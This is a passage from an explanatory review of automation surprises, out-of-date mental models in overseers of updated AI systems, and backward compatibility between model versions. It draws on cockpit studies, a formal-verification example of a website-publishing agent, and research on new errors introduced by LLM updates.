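The most useful result is that most pilots reported no loss of trust, even though the question reminded them that surprises can make automation seem less trustworthy, which if anything would push them towards reporting a loss. However, Parasuraman and Manzey claim only that a single contradiction *may* reduce trust considerably, and a pilot who traces a surprise to their own wrong entry has no reason to trust the machine less.

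The 89% figure is largely a result of how the questionnaire was worded. A pilot who remembers exclaiming "What is it doing now?" must have noticed something. Events that nobody noticed cannot appear in the answers, yet they are the most relevant to the complacency account. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that the pilots' memories may be biased and that pilots may prefer to recall surprises they resolved themselves.

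The most common cause pilots gave, "system malfunction", supports the sensemaking account only after reinterpretation. It could mean that something broke, that the design did not do what its designers intended, or that the system worked as intended but the pilot expected something else. De Boer and Dekker argue that strict certification makes the first two unlikely, so most of these answers must reflect a lack of understanding. That is plausible for airliners, but nobody checked the events themselves. Real faults do cause surprises. The damaged fuel valve caused one, and another crew in Rankin and colleagues' study had an autopilot that kept disconnecting, probably because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was still on the ground.

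De Boer and Dekker's percentages also have different denominators. They give 12% for too much trust or complacency, which is 38 of the 315 reasons that pilots ticked, or 21% of the 180 events. The 63% for malfunctions must be a share of events, because 63% of 315 is about 198, more than the number of events. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. When they rated the causes of surprises in general, they rated lack of knowledge slightly higher, at 3.1 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.9 for too much trust.

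The statistical tests also do not distinguish between the two explanations. They show that pilots did not spread their answers evenly over the available options, but neither explanation predicted an even spread. The survey is better evidence of how often pilots notice surprises, and how mild most of those surprises are, than of why they happen.

### Are complacency and situation awareness causes?

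Dekker's objection to the complacency account goes beyond the survey. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion that researchers have adopted without making it scientific. They argue that it replaces one label with another without breaking the problem into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could show it to be false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

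Blaming inattention risks circular reasoning. An investigator may say that a pilot missed a mode change because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is that the pilot missed the change. Explanations based on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, carry the same risk. Rankin and colleagues object that "loss of situation awareness" implies inattention and leaves out how expectations guide a person's search for information. They also cite a study by Weber and colleagues in which flight examiners disagreed widely in their ratings of pilots, particularly on situation awareness. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the criticism to the whole field, which they say treats people as components of a work system.

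Defenders reply that many experiments support the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, and that researchers can define all three in measurable terms. The experiment on constant reliability also answers part of the criticism, because Parasuraman and colleagues predicted which group would miss more faults, and the results could have proved them wrong.

But the charge of relabeling still has merit. The experiment showed that constant reliability made people miss more faults when they had other work to do. Calling this complacency adds nothing to the explanation, because the researchers inferred the complacency from the missed faults. An accident report would be more useful if it recorded how long the machine had behaved the same way, what else the pilot was doing and what the display showed. De Boer and Dekker add that terms such as complacency only serve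 to blame the operator. That is a good reason for investigators to avoid them, though it does not show that attention never lapses.

### What each account implies for remedies

If the problem is inattention, the obvious remedies are to give overseers fewer competing tasks, or to add an alarm or a second overseer who is not inattentive in the same way. Varying the machine's reliability on purpose would be perverse, because the group that worked with variable reliability stayed alert to a computer that kept missing faults.

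A more practical idea is to hand tasks back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman and colleagues tried this in a separate experiment, in which 18 people alternated between ten minutes with one task automated and ten minutes with every task manual. Automating one task generally improved performance on the others, though the benefit shrank with practice, and returning to manual control caused no lasting loss of performance. They did not test whether the handovers made people better at catching the automation's failures.

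Based on the sensemaking account, Rankin and colleagues want displays that help pilots see when their understanding of the situation is wrong. They also want training to include unexpected and ambiguous situations, because practicing known failures teaches pilots how to respond to a problem but not how to recognize it. The pilots in their study also recommended "staying ahead of the aircraft", which means continually predicting what it will do next so that they notice discrepancies early.

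There is less evidence that such training works. Mohrmann and Field (2026), in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, tested one approach and found that it led pilots to prepare more for contingencies. Better performance was correlated with good time management before starting on the problem, and with spending longer on uncertainties and contingencies. These correlations were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of relationships they had tested.

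## When an accurate mental model becomes out of date

Pilots use what they have learned about an aircraft to predict what it will do. If someone has since altered the aircraft, even a careful prediction may be wrong. Most research on mode confusion was about machines that stayed the same while people struggled to follow them. The overseer of an AI system may understand its behavior well for months and then lose track of it because a developer changed the system overnight.

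A belief about a system is **stale** when it used to be true but a change in the system has made it false in a way that matters for the overseer's task. A mental model is stale when it contains such a belief. The definition applies to single beliefs because no overseer's whole model is ever accurate, and most updates leave much of it intact. The change can come from a developer or from the system learning in use.

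In 1998, operators lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the sun. One factor, according to Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, was that nobody had told them about a functional change to the procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes. Leveson borrows the term "asynchronous evolution" for accidents in which one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in other parts. An operator's mental model can be one of the parts that fails to change.

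### Other ways to be wrong

Sarter and Woods describe pilots' mental models as "incomplete or buggy". A 737-300 pilot who never learned how the autothrottle behaves below 64 knots has had a gap in their model from the start. A good test at the end of training would reveal that gap, but it would not catch a belief that was accurate then and became out of date later. The overseer has probably also seen that belief confirmed many times since training, which makes it harder to doubt.

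Losing track of the current mode is a different problem from having an outdated mental model. According to Andre and Degani, a person needs three things to predict a machine: an accurate model of its states and the transitions between them, a way to sense the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to keep track of the current state. The driver whose cruise control surged on the exit ramp lacked only the third. An update makes the overseer's model itself inaccurate, so even a display that always shows the current mode may not help. If the update has changed what "review mode" does, the overseer will read the label correctly but expect the old behavior, which is mode confusion caused by an outdated model.

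An out-of-date mental model is also easy to confuse with a wrong estimate of a system's average reliability. Suppose a program reads 100 invoices a day and gets 90 right. Its overseer knows that it fails on the ten handwritten ones and checks those. After an update, the program reads handwriting perfectly but fails on ten invoices in foreign currencies. (The update's compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, is 80 out of 90.) The overseer still correctly believes that the program gets 90% right, but now checks the wrong ten. A survey asking how much the overseer trusts the program would not reveal this mistake.

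People also forget what they have learned, and a refresher course on the same material will help with that. But after an update, the system has changed rather than the person, so a refresher based on the old manual would reinforce the error.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, defines a related problem called update opacity, in which experts cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Update opacity can occur without staleness, because an expert can predict a model's outputs without being able to explain them. For example, a doctor may learn by trial and error that the new version of a diagnostic system overcalls pneumonia but have no idea why. Hatherley argues that opacity slows this relearning. That is plausible, but the argument rests on reasoning about how people adapt, not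 on a comparison of opaque and well-explained updates.

### Three hard cases

An update that changes only rare behavior may or may not make a mental model out of date, depending on what the overseer is responsible for. *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a small machine that always ends up in the same final state but takes a different route depending on a condition. An operator who only needs the machine to finish can ignore the condition, but one who needs it to pass through a particular state on the way must know whether the condition holds before starting.

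The same reasoning applies to a diagnostic system whose update changes its answers for one disease that a clinic sees once a year. The receptionist who uses it to sort appointments may lose nothing, but the specialist's belief about how the system handles that disease is out of date from the day of the update, and the specialist may get no sign of this for a year. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, similarly tie what they call materially relevant change to the people who use a system and the decisions they make with it. Developers therefore cannot tell which updates are important just by measuring how many outputs changed.

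A machine can stay the same while its inputs change. Engineers call this dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it now receives. Hatherley gives several medical examples. Wealthier people may move into a hospital's neighborhood and bring a different mix of diseases. A celebrity's diagnosis may send many more people to be tested for a rare condition. The hospital may replace its records software with a program that formats the same information differently.

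A doctor who believes the system is reliable for the hospital's patients may now be wrong in all of these cases. But nobody changed the system when the neighborhood changed, so in that case the doctor's belief is not stale in the sense used here. The case of the new records software is less clear, because Ferrario and Hatherley count changes to data pipelines as updates to the system if they can alter its outputs or what those outputs mean to users. On that view, the doctor's belief is stale even though the diagnostic model has not changed.

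*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an engineering method for analyzing accidents to AI, does not distinguish between changes in a system and changes in the world around it. In its example of a system that screens messages for bomb threats, the person in charge may have an outdated picture because the system has developed new capabilities or because the people making threats have adopted new coded language. Treating these together makes sense for estimating the danger, but not for choosing a remedy, because drift, such as the change in coded language, produces no update to announce and continues even if the software is frozen. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the system on newer data, which changes the system itself and can then make the overseer's beliefs stale in the strict sense.

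**An overseer may know about an update but not what it changed.** A notice that reads only "version 2 is now in use" gives the overseer reason to doubt their old expectations but nothing to replace them with. They can allow for some chance of different behavior, as with the agent and the locked file, but they do not know which behaviors to check more closely. If they keep relying on the old expectations, as busy people often will, their mental model is as out of date as if they had never seen the notice.

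Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways information about an update can fail to inform the people who need it. It may not have been recorded in a usable form. It may exist but stay in technical documents or another department, or arrive too late for the decision. Or it may reach users in a form that is too detailed, abstract or technical for them. A clinician in the middle of acute care, for example, cannot realistically read update documentation.

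Even a well-aimed explanation of a change may not make people expect the new behavior when it occurs. According to Barshi and colleagues, the crew of the second 737 MAX to crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, supposedly knew about MCAS and had taken refresher training on how to disable it. Other things were also going wrong in that cockpit, so the crash does not show that the training was useless.

### Running two diagrams side by side

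The definition of staleness depends on whether a mental model still fits the machine well enough for a task. For some machines, engineers can check this exactly. Degani and colleagues set out a method that Asaf Degani and the engineer Michael Heymann developed for autopilots. It requires four things:

- a diagram of the machine, showing every state and every event that moves it from one state to another
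- a simpler diagram of the same kind, showing what the user believes
- a description of the interface, which determines which of the machine's events the user can see
- a precise statement of the task.

The interface shows the user some of the machine's events individually, merges others so that different events look the same, and hides the rest.

The analyst then runs the two diagrams together, starting them in matching states. Whenever an event moves the machine to a new state, the analyst makes the corresponding move in the user's diagram, or leaves that diagram where it is if the event was hidden from the user. Each step produces a pair of states, the machine's actual state and the one the user believes it is in. The analyst follows every possible event from every pair to list all the pairs that could occur.

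A user's diagram of the machine can be faulty in two ways. It is wrong if the machine makes a visible move for which the diagram has no arrow. It is too coarse if what looks to the user like the same action from the same starting point can have different outcomes, and the task requires the user to know which one to expect. A diagram with neither fault is adequate for the task, however much it leaves out.

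Degani and colleagues tried this on the autopilot of a modern airliner, using the manufacturer's training manual as the user's diagram. According to the manual, if the pilot selected a new altitude while the aircraft was leveling off at its target, and the aircraft had already passed that new altitude, it would fly on without leveling off. In fact, the outcome depended on the altitude at which the aircraft had begun to level off.

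Suppose an aircraft climbing to 27,000 feet begins to level off at 26,000, and the pilot selects a new altitude as it passes 26,600. If the pilot selects 25,500, the aircraft keeps climbing with no upper limit. If the pilot selects 26,300, the aircraft goes to 26,300, although according to the manual it should keep climbing. The cockpit does not display the altitude at which leveling off began, so the pilot cannot tell the two cases apart. Pilots who trusted this manual were wrong from the start, so theirs is not a case of an accurate mental model becoming out of date.

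The paper also quotes an incident report from a crew who were leveling off at 27,000 feet when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000, but the aircraft continued to climb slowly. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. The incident shows how dangerous the transition is, but the manual's mistake did not cause it, because the manual correctly described what the autopilot would do when the selected altitude was that far below the aircraft.

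### Changing one arrow

The same check shows how an update can make an adequate mental model out of date. In this example, an AI agent writes pages for a company's website, and an overseer decides what to publish, using buttons marked Submit, Approve, Reject and Edit. The agent tests each draft in the background, and the display does not show when the test has finished. The table shows the whole machine before and after an update that changes one transition.

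| Machine's state | Display | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Untested draft | Draft | Tests finish → 2; Submit → 3 | Same |
| 2. Tested draft | Draft | Submit → 3 | Submit → 4 |
| 3. Waiting for approval | In review | Approve → 4; Reject → 1 | Same |
| 4. Published | Live | Edit → 1 | Same |

The overseer's diagram has only three states. Submit moves a page from Draft to In review. From there, Approve moves it to Live and Reject returns it to Draft. Edit moves a page from Live to Draft. The overseer's task is to know, before pressing a button, whether it will publish the page.

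Before the update, only four pairs can occur: (1, Draft), (2, Draft), (3, In review) and (4, Live). Submit sends either kind of draft to review, and only Approve publishes anything. The overseer does not know that the machine has separate states for tested and untested drafts, and does not need to know.

When the check is repeated with the updated machine and the same overseer, pressing Submit immediately from (1, Draft) still leads to (3, In review). But if the tests finish first, the machine moves unseen to state 2, giving (2, Draft). Pressing Submit then leads to a new pair, (4, In review), in which the page is public but the overseer expects a chance to reject it. The formal check also finds a missing arrow here, because the machine now allows Edit and the overseer's diagram doesn't include it during review. The display now shows "Live", so an overseer who looks will have an automation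 surprise, but only after the page is public.

An overseer who usually submits drafts before the tests finish could use the updated agent for weeks and see only the old behavior, so each draft would seem to confirm an outdated belief about the agent.

Telling the overseer exactly what changed would not solve the problem either. Their corrected diagram would have two arrows for Submit, one from Draft to In review and the other from Draft to Live. The display would still show "Draft" in both cases, so they could not tell which arrow applied. The driver with the cruise control had the same problem. The display was adequate until the update, but now the company would have to show whether the tests have finished, or undo the change.

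Degani and colleagues also outline a way to find the smallest display that would work. It starts by grouping the machine's states as broadly as the task allows, then splits a group only where the same button can lead to outcomes that differ in ways that matter. In this example, the display needs only one new distinction, between tested and untested drafts.

Other researchers have used related methods on many kinds of interface. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that these methods can prove that a suitably scaled model of a system has or lacks a given property. The proof is about the model, so somebody has to keep the machine's diagram up to date too.

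### The argument from cockpits to AI

The website agent was easy to analyze because its rules fit in a table. Whether the research on pilots applies to AI systems whose developers retrain them is less obvious. The case for thinking so has five premises:

1. People who oversee AI use a mental model to decide when to check its work and when to step in.
2. In cockpits, operators with a wrong mental model often stepped in late or not at all, and many did not know that it was wrong.
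3. The cause was the mismatch between the mental model and the machine, and it would have had the same effect whatever had produced it.
4. Updates to AI systems produce mismatches of this kind.
5. Overseers of AI get no better feedback about a mismatch than pilots did.

If all five are true, updates should catch the overseers of AI systems out much as modes caught out pilots.

The simulator studies support the claim about pilots. The claim that AI overseers rely on mental models is also reasonable. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, cites earlier work in which mental models shaped how far people trusted and relied on AI. But the organizers of a research workshop, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), warn that opaque, adaptive systems that can act across a user's files and applications may make such models harder to form, and harder for researchers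 to study. A mental model can only become out of date if it was once accurate, so the argument is most convincing for people with long experience of one system on a narrow task, such as a radiologist who has learned which scans to read again.

The argument depends on the third premise, that a mismatch has the same effect whatever produced it. The side-by-side check supports this premise logically, because the pair (4, In review) is the same whether the machine changed or the overseer misread the manual, and the page is public either way. The two cases may still differ psychologically. The pilots in the simulator mostly had gaps in their knowledge, while the overseer of an updated system has a belief that experience has confirmed. Outdated beliefs might therefore persist longer than gaps, but the cockpit studies did not test this.

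Evidence suggests that updates change behavior in ways their makers did not intend. Hatherley cites research in which adding training data sometimes made a model less accurate overall, or worse for the group it already served worst. Even presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Smaller changes may matter too. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* gives a hypothetical example in which adding one keyword to a system prompt makes a screening system flag far too many messages. How often such changes affect something an overseer relies on will vary by system.

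The premise about feedback is true of only some work. A programmer whose tests fail a minute after an agent edits the code gets better feedback than most pilots. A loan officer may wait years to learn that an approved borrower was a bad risk, and will never learn whether the applicants the system rejected would have repaid.

### What the comparison leaves out

An airliner has a fixed set of modes. Its manual describes them, though not always correctly, and pilots use the same ones flight after flight. A pilot who is surprised when vertical speed mode changes to level change mode can look up the reason and use that knowledge on later flights. But when a developer retrains an AI system, nobody can list everything that the new weights do differently, and once the developer retires the old version, what people learned about its quirks may never be useful again.

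No one can run Degani and Heymann's check on a language model either, because it requires a complete diagram of the machine and assumes that each input in each state has exactly one result. Language models have no such diagram, and many products choose each word partly at random, so the same request can get different answers even when the model hasn't changed. One unexpected answer is therefore weak evidence of a change. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which compares AI developers with the organizations behind the 737 MAX and *Challenger* disasters, lists a similar limit to this comparison. AI systems fail in more diffuse ways, their relevant properties are harder to measure, and it is often unclear whether odd behavior is a warning sign or normal.

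These differences are serious enough to make it unsafe to apply figures from aviation, such as the share of pilots who missed a particular transition, to AI. They also rule out remedies that depend on a complete list of modes. They are much weaker evidence that overseers of AI are safe from outdated beliefs, because changes that nobody has listed are harder to learn than changes described in a manual. Parts of an AI product are also still ordinary software. The rules for when an agent must ask permission, which tools it may use and what happens when someone presses Submit often have a manageable number of states. A developer could run the check on those parts before each release, though not on the model itself.

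Another objection is that people change too. A senior colleague may give different advice this year without explaining why, and medical guidelines change regularly. Hatherley accepts that this can also cause harm, as when frequent and poorly explained changes to the rules on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic left doctors confused and distrustful. But he argues that software is a greater concern because a human expert can answer questions about a change of mind, is less likely to change dramatically after a minor update, and affects fewer decisions. The number of decisions affected is the strongest of these reasons. Language models can also answer questions about their behavior, though their answers may be misleading, so the first reason now depends less on whether an explanation is available than on whether it is true.

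Cockpit software also changed more than the objection about fixed modes implies. In the survey of 737-300 pilots, 54 reports were about entries rejected because of differing software versions, almost twice as many as were about uncommanded mode transitions. Sarter and Woods concluded that software "changes and evolves throughout the life of the system" and that problems managing its versions could cause difficulties for crews.

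This is early evidence that small software differences can confuse experienced operators, but the pilots' mental models had not necessarily gone out of date. Three versions were in service at once, so a pilot's habit could be right on one aircraft and wrong on the next. Hatherley describes the same problem for a doctor who works at two hospitals, each of which has updated its own copy of a diagnostic system. The survey does not show how many pilots had an outdated belief because they learned one format before the others arrived, and how many had lost track of which version they were using.

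When the pilots used the wrong format, the computer rejected the entry, so they knew at once that something was wrong. An updated AI system, by contrast, will usually accept a request worded exactly as before and may then carry it out differently.

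## Updates that make the system better and the team worse

A doctor uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days, so that she can offer them an expensive support program. The system is right for 95% of patients, and over a year she learns that she can rely on it for elderly ones. The developer then releases a version that is right for 98% of patients, but its mistakes are on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts its predictions for them, so some of her decisions get worse.

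*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses this invented example to argue that developers should judge an update by how well the person and the system perform together. Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. The paper applies the same idea to what a user has learned about an AI system.

### Local and global compatibility

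An update is **locally compatible** with a user if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. It is **globally compatible** if the new version is right in every case where the old one was, whether or not anyone trusted it. Suppose the new errors were all on younger patients, and the doctor checks the system's predictions for those patients anyway. The update would be locally compatible with her, but not with a colleague who trusts the system with younger patients.

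A developer with many users can't track what each of them has learned, so global compatibility is the more practical target. Few updates meet it fully, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes by its compatibility, the same score as in the invoice example:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means no new errors. Bansal and colleagues add that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but that does not follow from the formula. Suppose the doctor's system handles 1,000 patients. The old version gets 950 right, and the new version's 20 errors are all among those 950. The score is then 930/950, or about 0.98, even though every error is new to the doctor. When both versions are very accurate, the score cannot be low, so a high score is less reassuring than it looks. The score also does not show whether the new errors are in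 cases that users have stopped checking.

### A game about defective boxes

To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues built a web game in which paid online workers labeled box-like objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so players could improve only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as any that were both blue and square.

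In each round, the player either accepted Marvin's label or pressed "compute", which stood for doing the work oneself. Accepting a label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Computing always gave the right answer but earned nothing, to account for the time the work would take. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted every label would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn when to trust Marvin.

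The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, in one of three ways:

- The rule for when Marvin made errors stayed the same.
- The rule became narrower, for example covering only small blue squares, so there were no new errors.
- The rule changed so that Marvin failed on some objects it had previously got right.

Players who got the third kind of update did worse than they would have with no update, even though Marvin was now more accurate. Their results fell after the change and leveled off again as they learned the new rule. Compatible updates improved results. The second and third groups both went from a two-feature rule to a three-feature rule, so the more complicated rule does not explain the difference between them.

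The game shows that a more accurate system can make a team worse, but the game is a poor guide to how long the harm lasts. Players found out after every round whether Marvin had been right, and they only had to learn a rule about a few visible features. The doctor has to wait 30 days to learn whether a prediction was right, and there may be no short rule that describes the new errors.

### What one update costs

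We can use the game's payoffs to calculate the loss from an incompatible update. Suppose a user has 1,000 cases and trusts the old version on exactly the 800 it gets right. An update then raises accuracy to 85% with a compatibility of 0.9. The new version gets 720 of the original 800 right, plus 130 that the old version got wrong.

| User | Accepts | Right | Wrong | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 800 | 800 | 0 | $32 |
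| After it, trusting the same 800 cases | 800 | 720 | 80 | $16 |
| After it, having fully relearned | 850 | 850 | 0 | $34 |
| After it, accepting everything | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | $10 |

The update halves the earnings of a user who carries on as before, because new errors cost more than new successes bring in. With each new error, the user loses the 4 cents they used to earn and pays a 16-cent penalty, for a total of 20 cents. Each additional right answer earns 4 cents, but only once the user has learned to accept it.

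If the user carries on as before for 1,000 cases and then relearns everything at once, they are $16 worse off than if there had been no update. From then on they earn $2 more per 1,000 cases than they used to, so it takes another 8,000 cases to recover the loss. More generally, the number of later cases needed to make up for each case handled with a stale mental model is

a(1 − C)(g + l) / ((a′ − a)g)

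where a and a′ are the old and new accuracy, g is the gain from accepting a right answer and l is the loss from accepting a wrong one. Here that is (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.04) = 8.

This makes frequent updates expensive. If the next update arrives 5,000 cases after the first, the user is still $8 behind when they have to start relearning. Small updates are even worse if they cause as many new errors as large ones. If accuracy rises by only 2.5 points and compatibility is 0.9, it takes 16 later cases to recover the loss from each stale case. If accuracy does not rise at all, the user never recovers the loss. A developer might therefore do better to combine several small improvements into one release, as long as that release does not contain all their new errors.

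The figure of 8,000 assumes that the user's mental model is perfect before the update, the mix of cases stays the same, and the user's own work is always right. A user with a rough mental model would lose less from the update. The figure also assumes that an error costs four times as much as a right answer earns. If the penalty were 4 cents, recovery would take 3,200 cases.

The most doubtful assumption is that the user learns nothing for 1,000 cases and then learns everything. In the game, results leveled off well within the 75 rounds after the update. If a user relearns after 50 cases, recovery takes only 400. But people can be slow to revise their opinion of an AI. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it perform worse. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in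 which 240 people each saw whether 30 of an AI's answers were right, and after each one rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating stayed the same 67.3% of the time. When it did change, it changed by about as much as a standard Bayesian calculation would predict. This suggests that people may relearn in jumps, which would make the assumption less artificial than it looks. However, an unchanged rating may hide a small change of mind, and a single overall rating cannot show whether someone has learned *which* cases go wrong.

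### A training penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary updates are by training classifiers to predict whether a convicted person would reoffend, whether a borrower would fail to repay and whether a patient would die in the hospital. They trained the old version of each classifier on 200 examples and the new version on 5,000. They used both logistic regression and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The performance score in the table is the chance that the classifier gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it did not.

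| Prediction | Classifier | Old score | New score | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Failure to repay | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

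Every performance score improved, yet in the worst case, a compatibility of 0.40, the new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the old one had got right. The performance score measures only how well the classifier ranks cases, while compatibility also depends on the cutoff at which a risk becomes a "yes". In that worst case, accuracy can have risen only if the old version was right in at most 62.5% of cases. If it was right more often, the new version ranked patients better but made more wrong predictions. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a bigger change than most updates to a system already in use.

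New errors are common because ordinary training takes no account of the previous version. For each example, it penalizes the classifier by a loss L, which is larger the less probability the classifier gives to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

L_c = L + λD

D equals L if the old version got the example right and zero otherwise. With λ set to 1, a mistake on an example the old version got right therefore counts double. The developer raises λ for a more compatible update and lowers it to give more weight to overall performance.

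In their tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced performance only a little, but getting close to full compatibility reduced it much more. They also tried training the new version to imitate the old version's probabilities. This worked less well, because the old version was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

Hatherley points out that this trade-off is awkward when the system is updated because the world has changed, since keeping old answers limits how far the new version can adapt. The penalty and the score also require knowing which old answers were right, and in medicine and elsewhere there may be no agreed correct answer.

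### Changed behavior and lost ability in GPT-4

Language models brought the problem to many more people. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. It reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

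*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to an early version of the paper, argues that the paper showed a change in behavior but not a loss of ability. That early version tested 500 numbers, all of them prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite". Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check. The paper also counted GPT-4's code as a failure if extra text stopped it from running directly, without checking whether the code itself was correct. Zou, one of the paper's authors, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

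The criticism is right about ability, but users still had reason to complain, as the compatibility score shows. If an update switches a model from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite", its accuracy on an even mix of prime and composite numbers stays at 50%, but its compatibility is zero because it now gets wrong every number it used to get right. The critics accept that such changes can break an established way of working. Distinguishing behavior from ability still helps in choosing a remedy, because a new prompt may restore a behavior but cannot supply an ability the model never had.

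### New errors in more recent models

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models rate how relevant a passage was to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, a task that companies might well give to a model and then leave running. They compared the ratings with human ones, keeping the prompts the same and changing only the model.

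With a simple prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human ratings from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on another. The same update raised agreement on both sets when the prompt had the model answer a fixed list of questions about each passage.

The rate of new errors under the simple prompt was 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the old model's correct ratings, but it fits their accuracy figures only as a share of all ratings. The old model was right about 58% of the time, so compatibility was about 0.52. Studies differ on which of these shares they report, so their figures are easy to misread.

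The same study covers versions 3.5 to 3.8 of Gemini Flash, which Google released within three and a half months in 2026. The last update caused new errors in only 2.3% of ratings under the simple prompt, a compatibility of about 0.95. But accuracy rose by only about half a point, so with the payoffs from the box game, it would take roughly 20 later cases to make up the loss from each stale one.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of smaller models that anyone can download. Some of their results, converted to compatibility scores, are:

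| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | School math problems | +3.1 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Hard multiple-choice questions | +2.1 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Short programming tasks | +6.1 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 | Competition math problems | +1.8 | 0.45 |

The same Qwen update was almost fully compatible on one test, but on another the updated model got wrong nearly three in ten of the questions the old version had answered correctly. A single compatibility score for a general-purpose model would therefore mean little. The Mistral result also comes from a small sample, because the old version had solved only 449 of the problems.

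Some of these new errors must be on questions the old Qwen model had answered correctly by luck. It got about 41% of the multiple-choice questions right and had to answer without working through them, so some of its right answers were probably guesses that users could not have learned to rely on.

To separate luck from lasting change, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 such questions to each version ten times. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the model got reliably better on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. For half of the questions that changed, the number of right answers out of ten rose or fell by at least nine. Llama 3.1 got worse mostly in physics and Qwen 3 mostly in law, so a user's experience of upgrading would have depended on the subject they asked about.

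One of Cacioli's checks found that randomly swapping the version labels would have produced as many deteriorations for Qwen, which weakens that result. But swapping labels turns improvements into deteriorations and vice versa, so the check seems to test the direction of the changes more than whether they happened. Cacioli also compared the method with the usual practice of asking each question once. For the Llama update, asking once missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were noise.

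Sheng and Lu, like Cacioli, studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's leading systems. The school math result suggests that stronger models leave less room for new errors on the same questions. But people also give stronger models harder work, which leaves more room for new errors.

### Reducing new errors

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, adapted the idea of a training penalty to language models. They trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on top of the new model. When the adapted model predicted the next piece of text wrongly, training pulled it toward the old model's prediction, and when it predicted correctly, training kept it close to the new model's.

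On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 trained for the task were almost equally accurate (72.7% and 72.9%), but new errors made up 10.3% of all answers. The adapter cut this to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It helped least when the new model was much more accurate than the old one. The update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy by eight points on the same test, and there the adapter slightly increased the number of new errors.

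Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that when the new version can't avoid a mistake, it should make the same one as the old version, because users may have learned to work around it. Bansal's score doesn't measure this, since it counts only cases that the old version got right. The argument makes sense for a harmless quirk, but Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method could also carry the old model's biases into the new one.

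A simpler method is to blend the weights of the old and new classifiers. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) did this in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* and got fewer new errors while keeping the new classifier's higher accuracy.

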